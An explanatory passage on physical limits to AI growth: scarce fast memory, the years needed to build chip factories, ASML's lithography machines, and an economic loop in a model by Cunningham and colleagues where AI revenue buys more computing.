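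AI chips also need large amounts of very fast memory, which only three companies make in quantity. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that customers had already bought all the memory chips it could produce in 2026. Adding capacity takes years. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it sold 44 of them in 2024.

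A rich AI company can get round these limits by outbidding others for chips and power. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their model as an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more computing. The loop works well for one company but less well for the whole industry, because when every company bids for the same memory, much of the extra money raises the price until somebody builds another factory. AI systems that design better chips can get more computing out of each factory, but they can't yet do much to shorten the three years it takes to build one.
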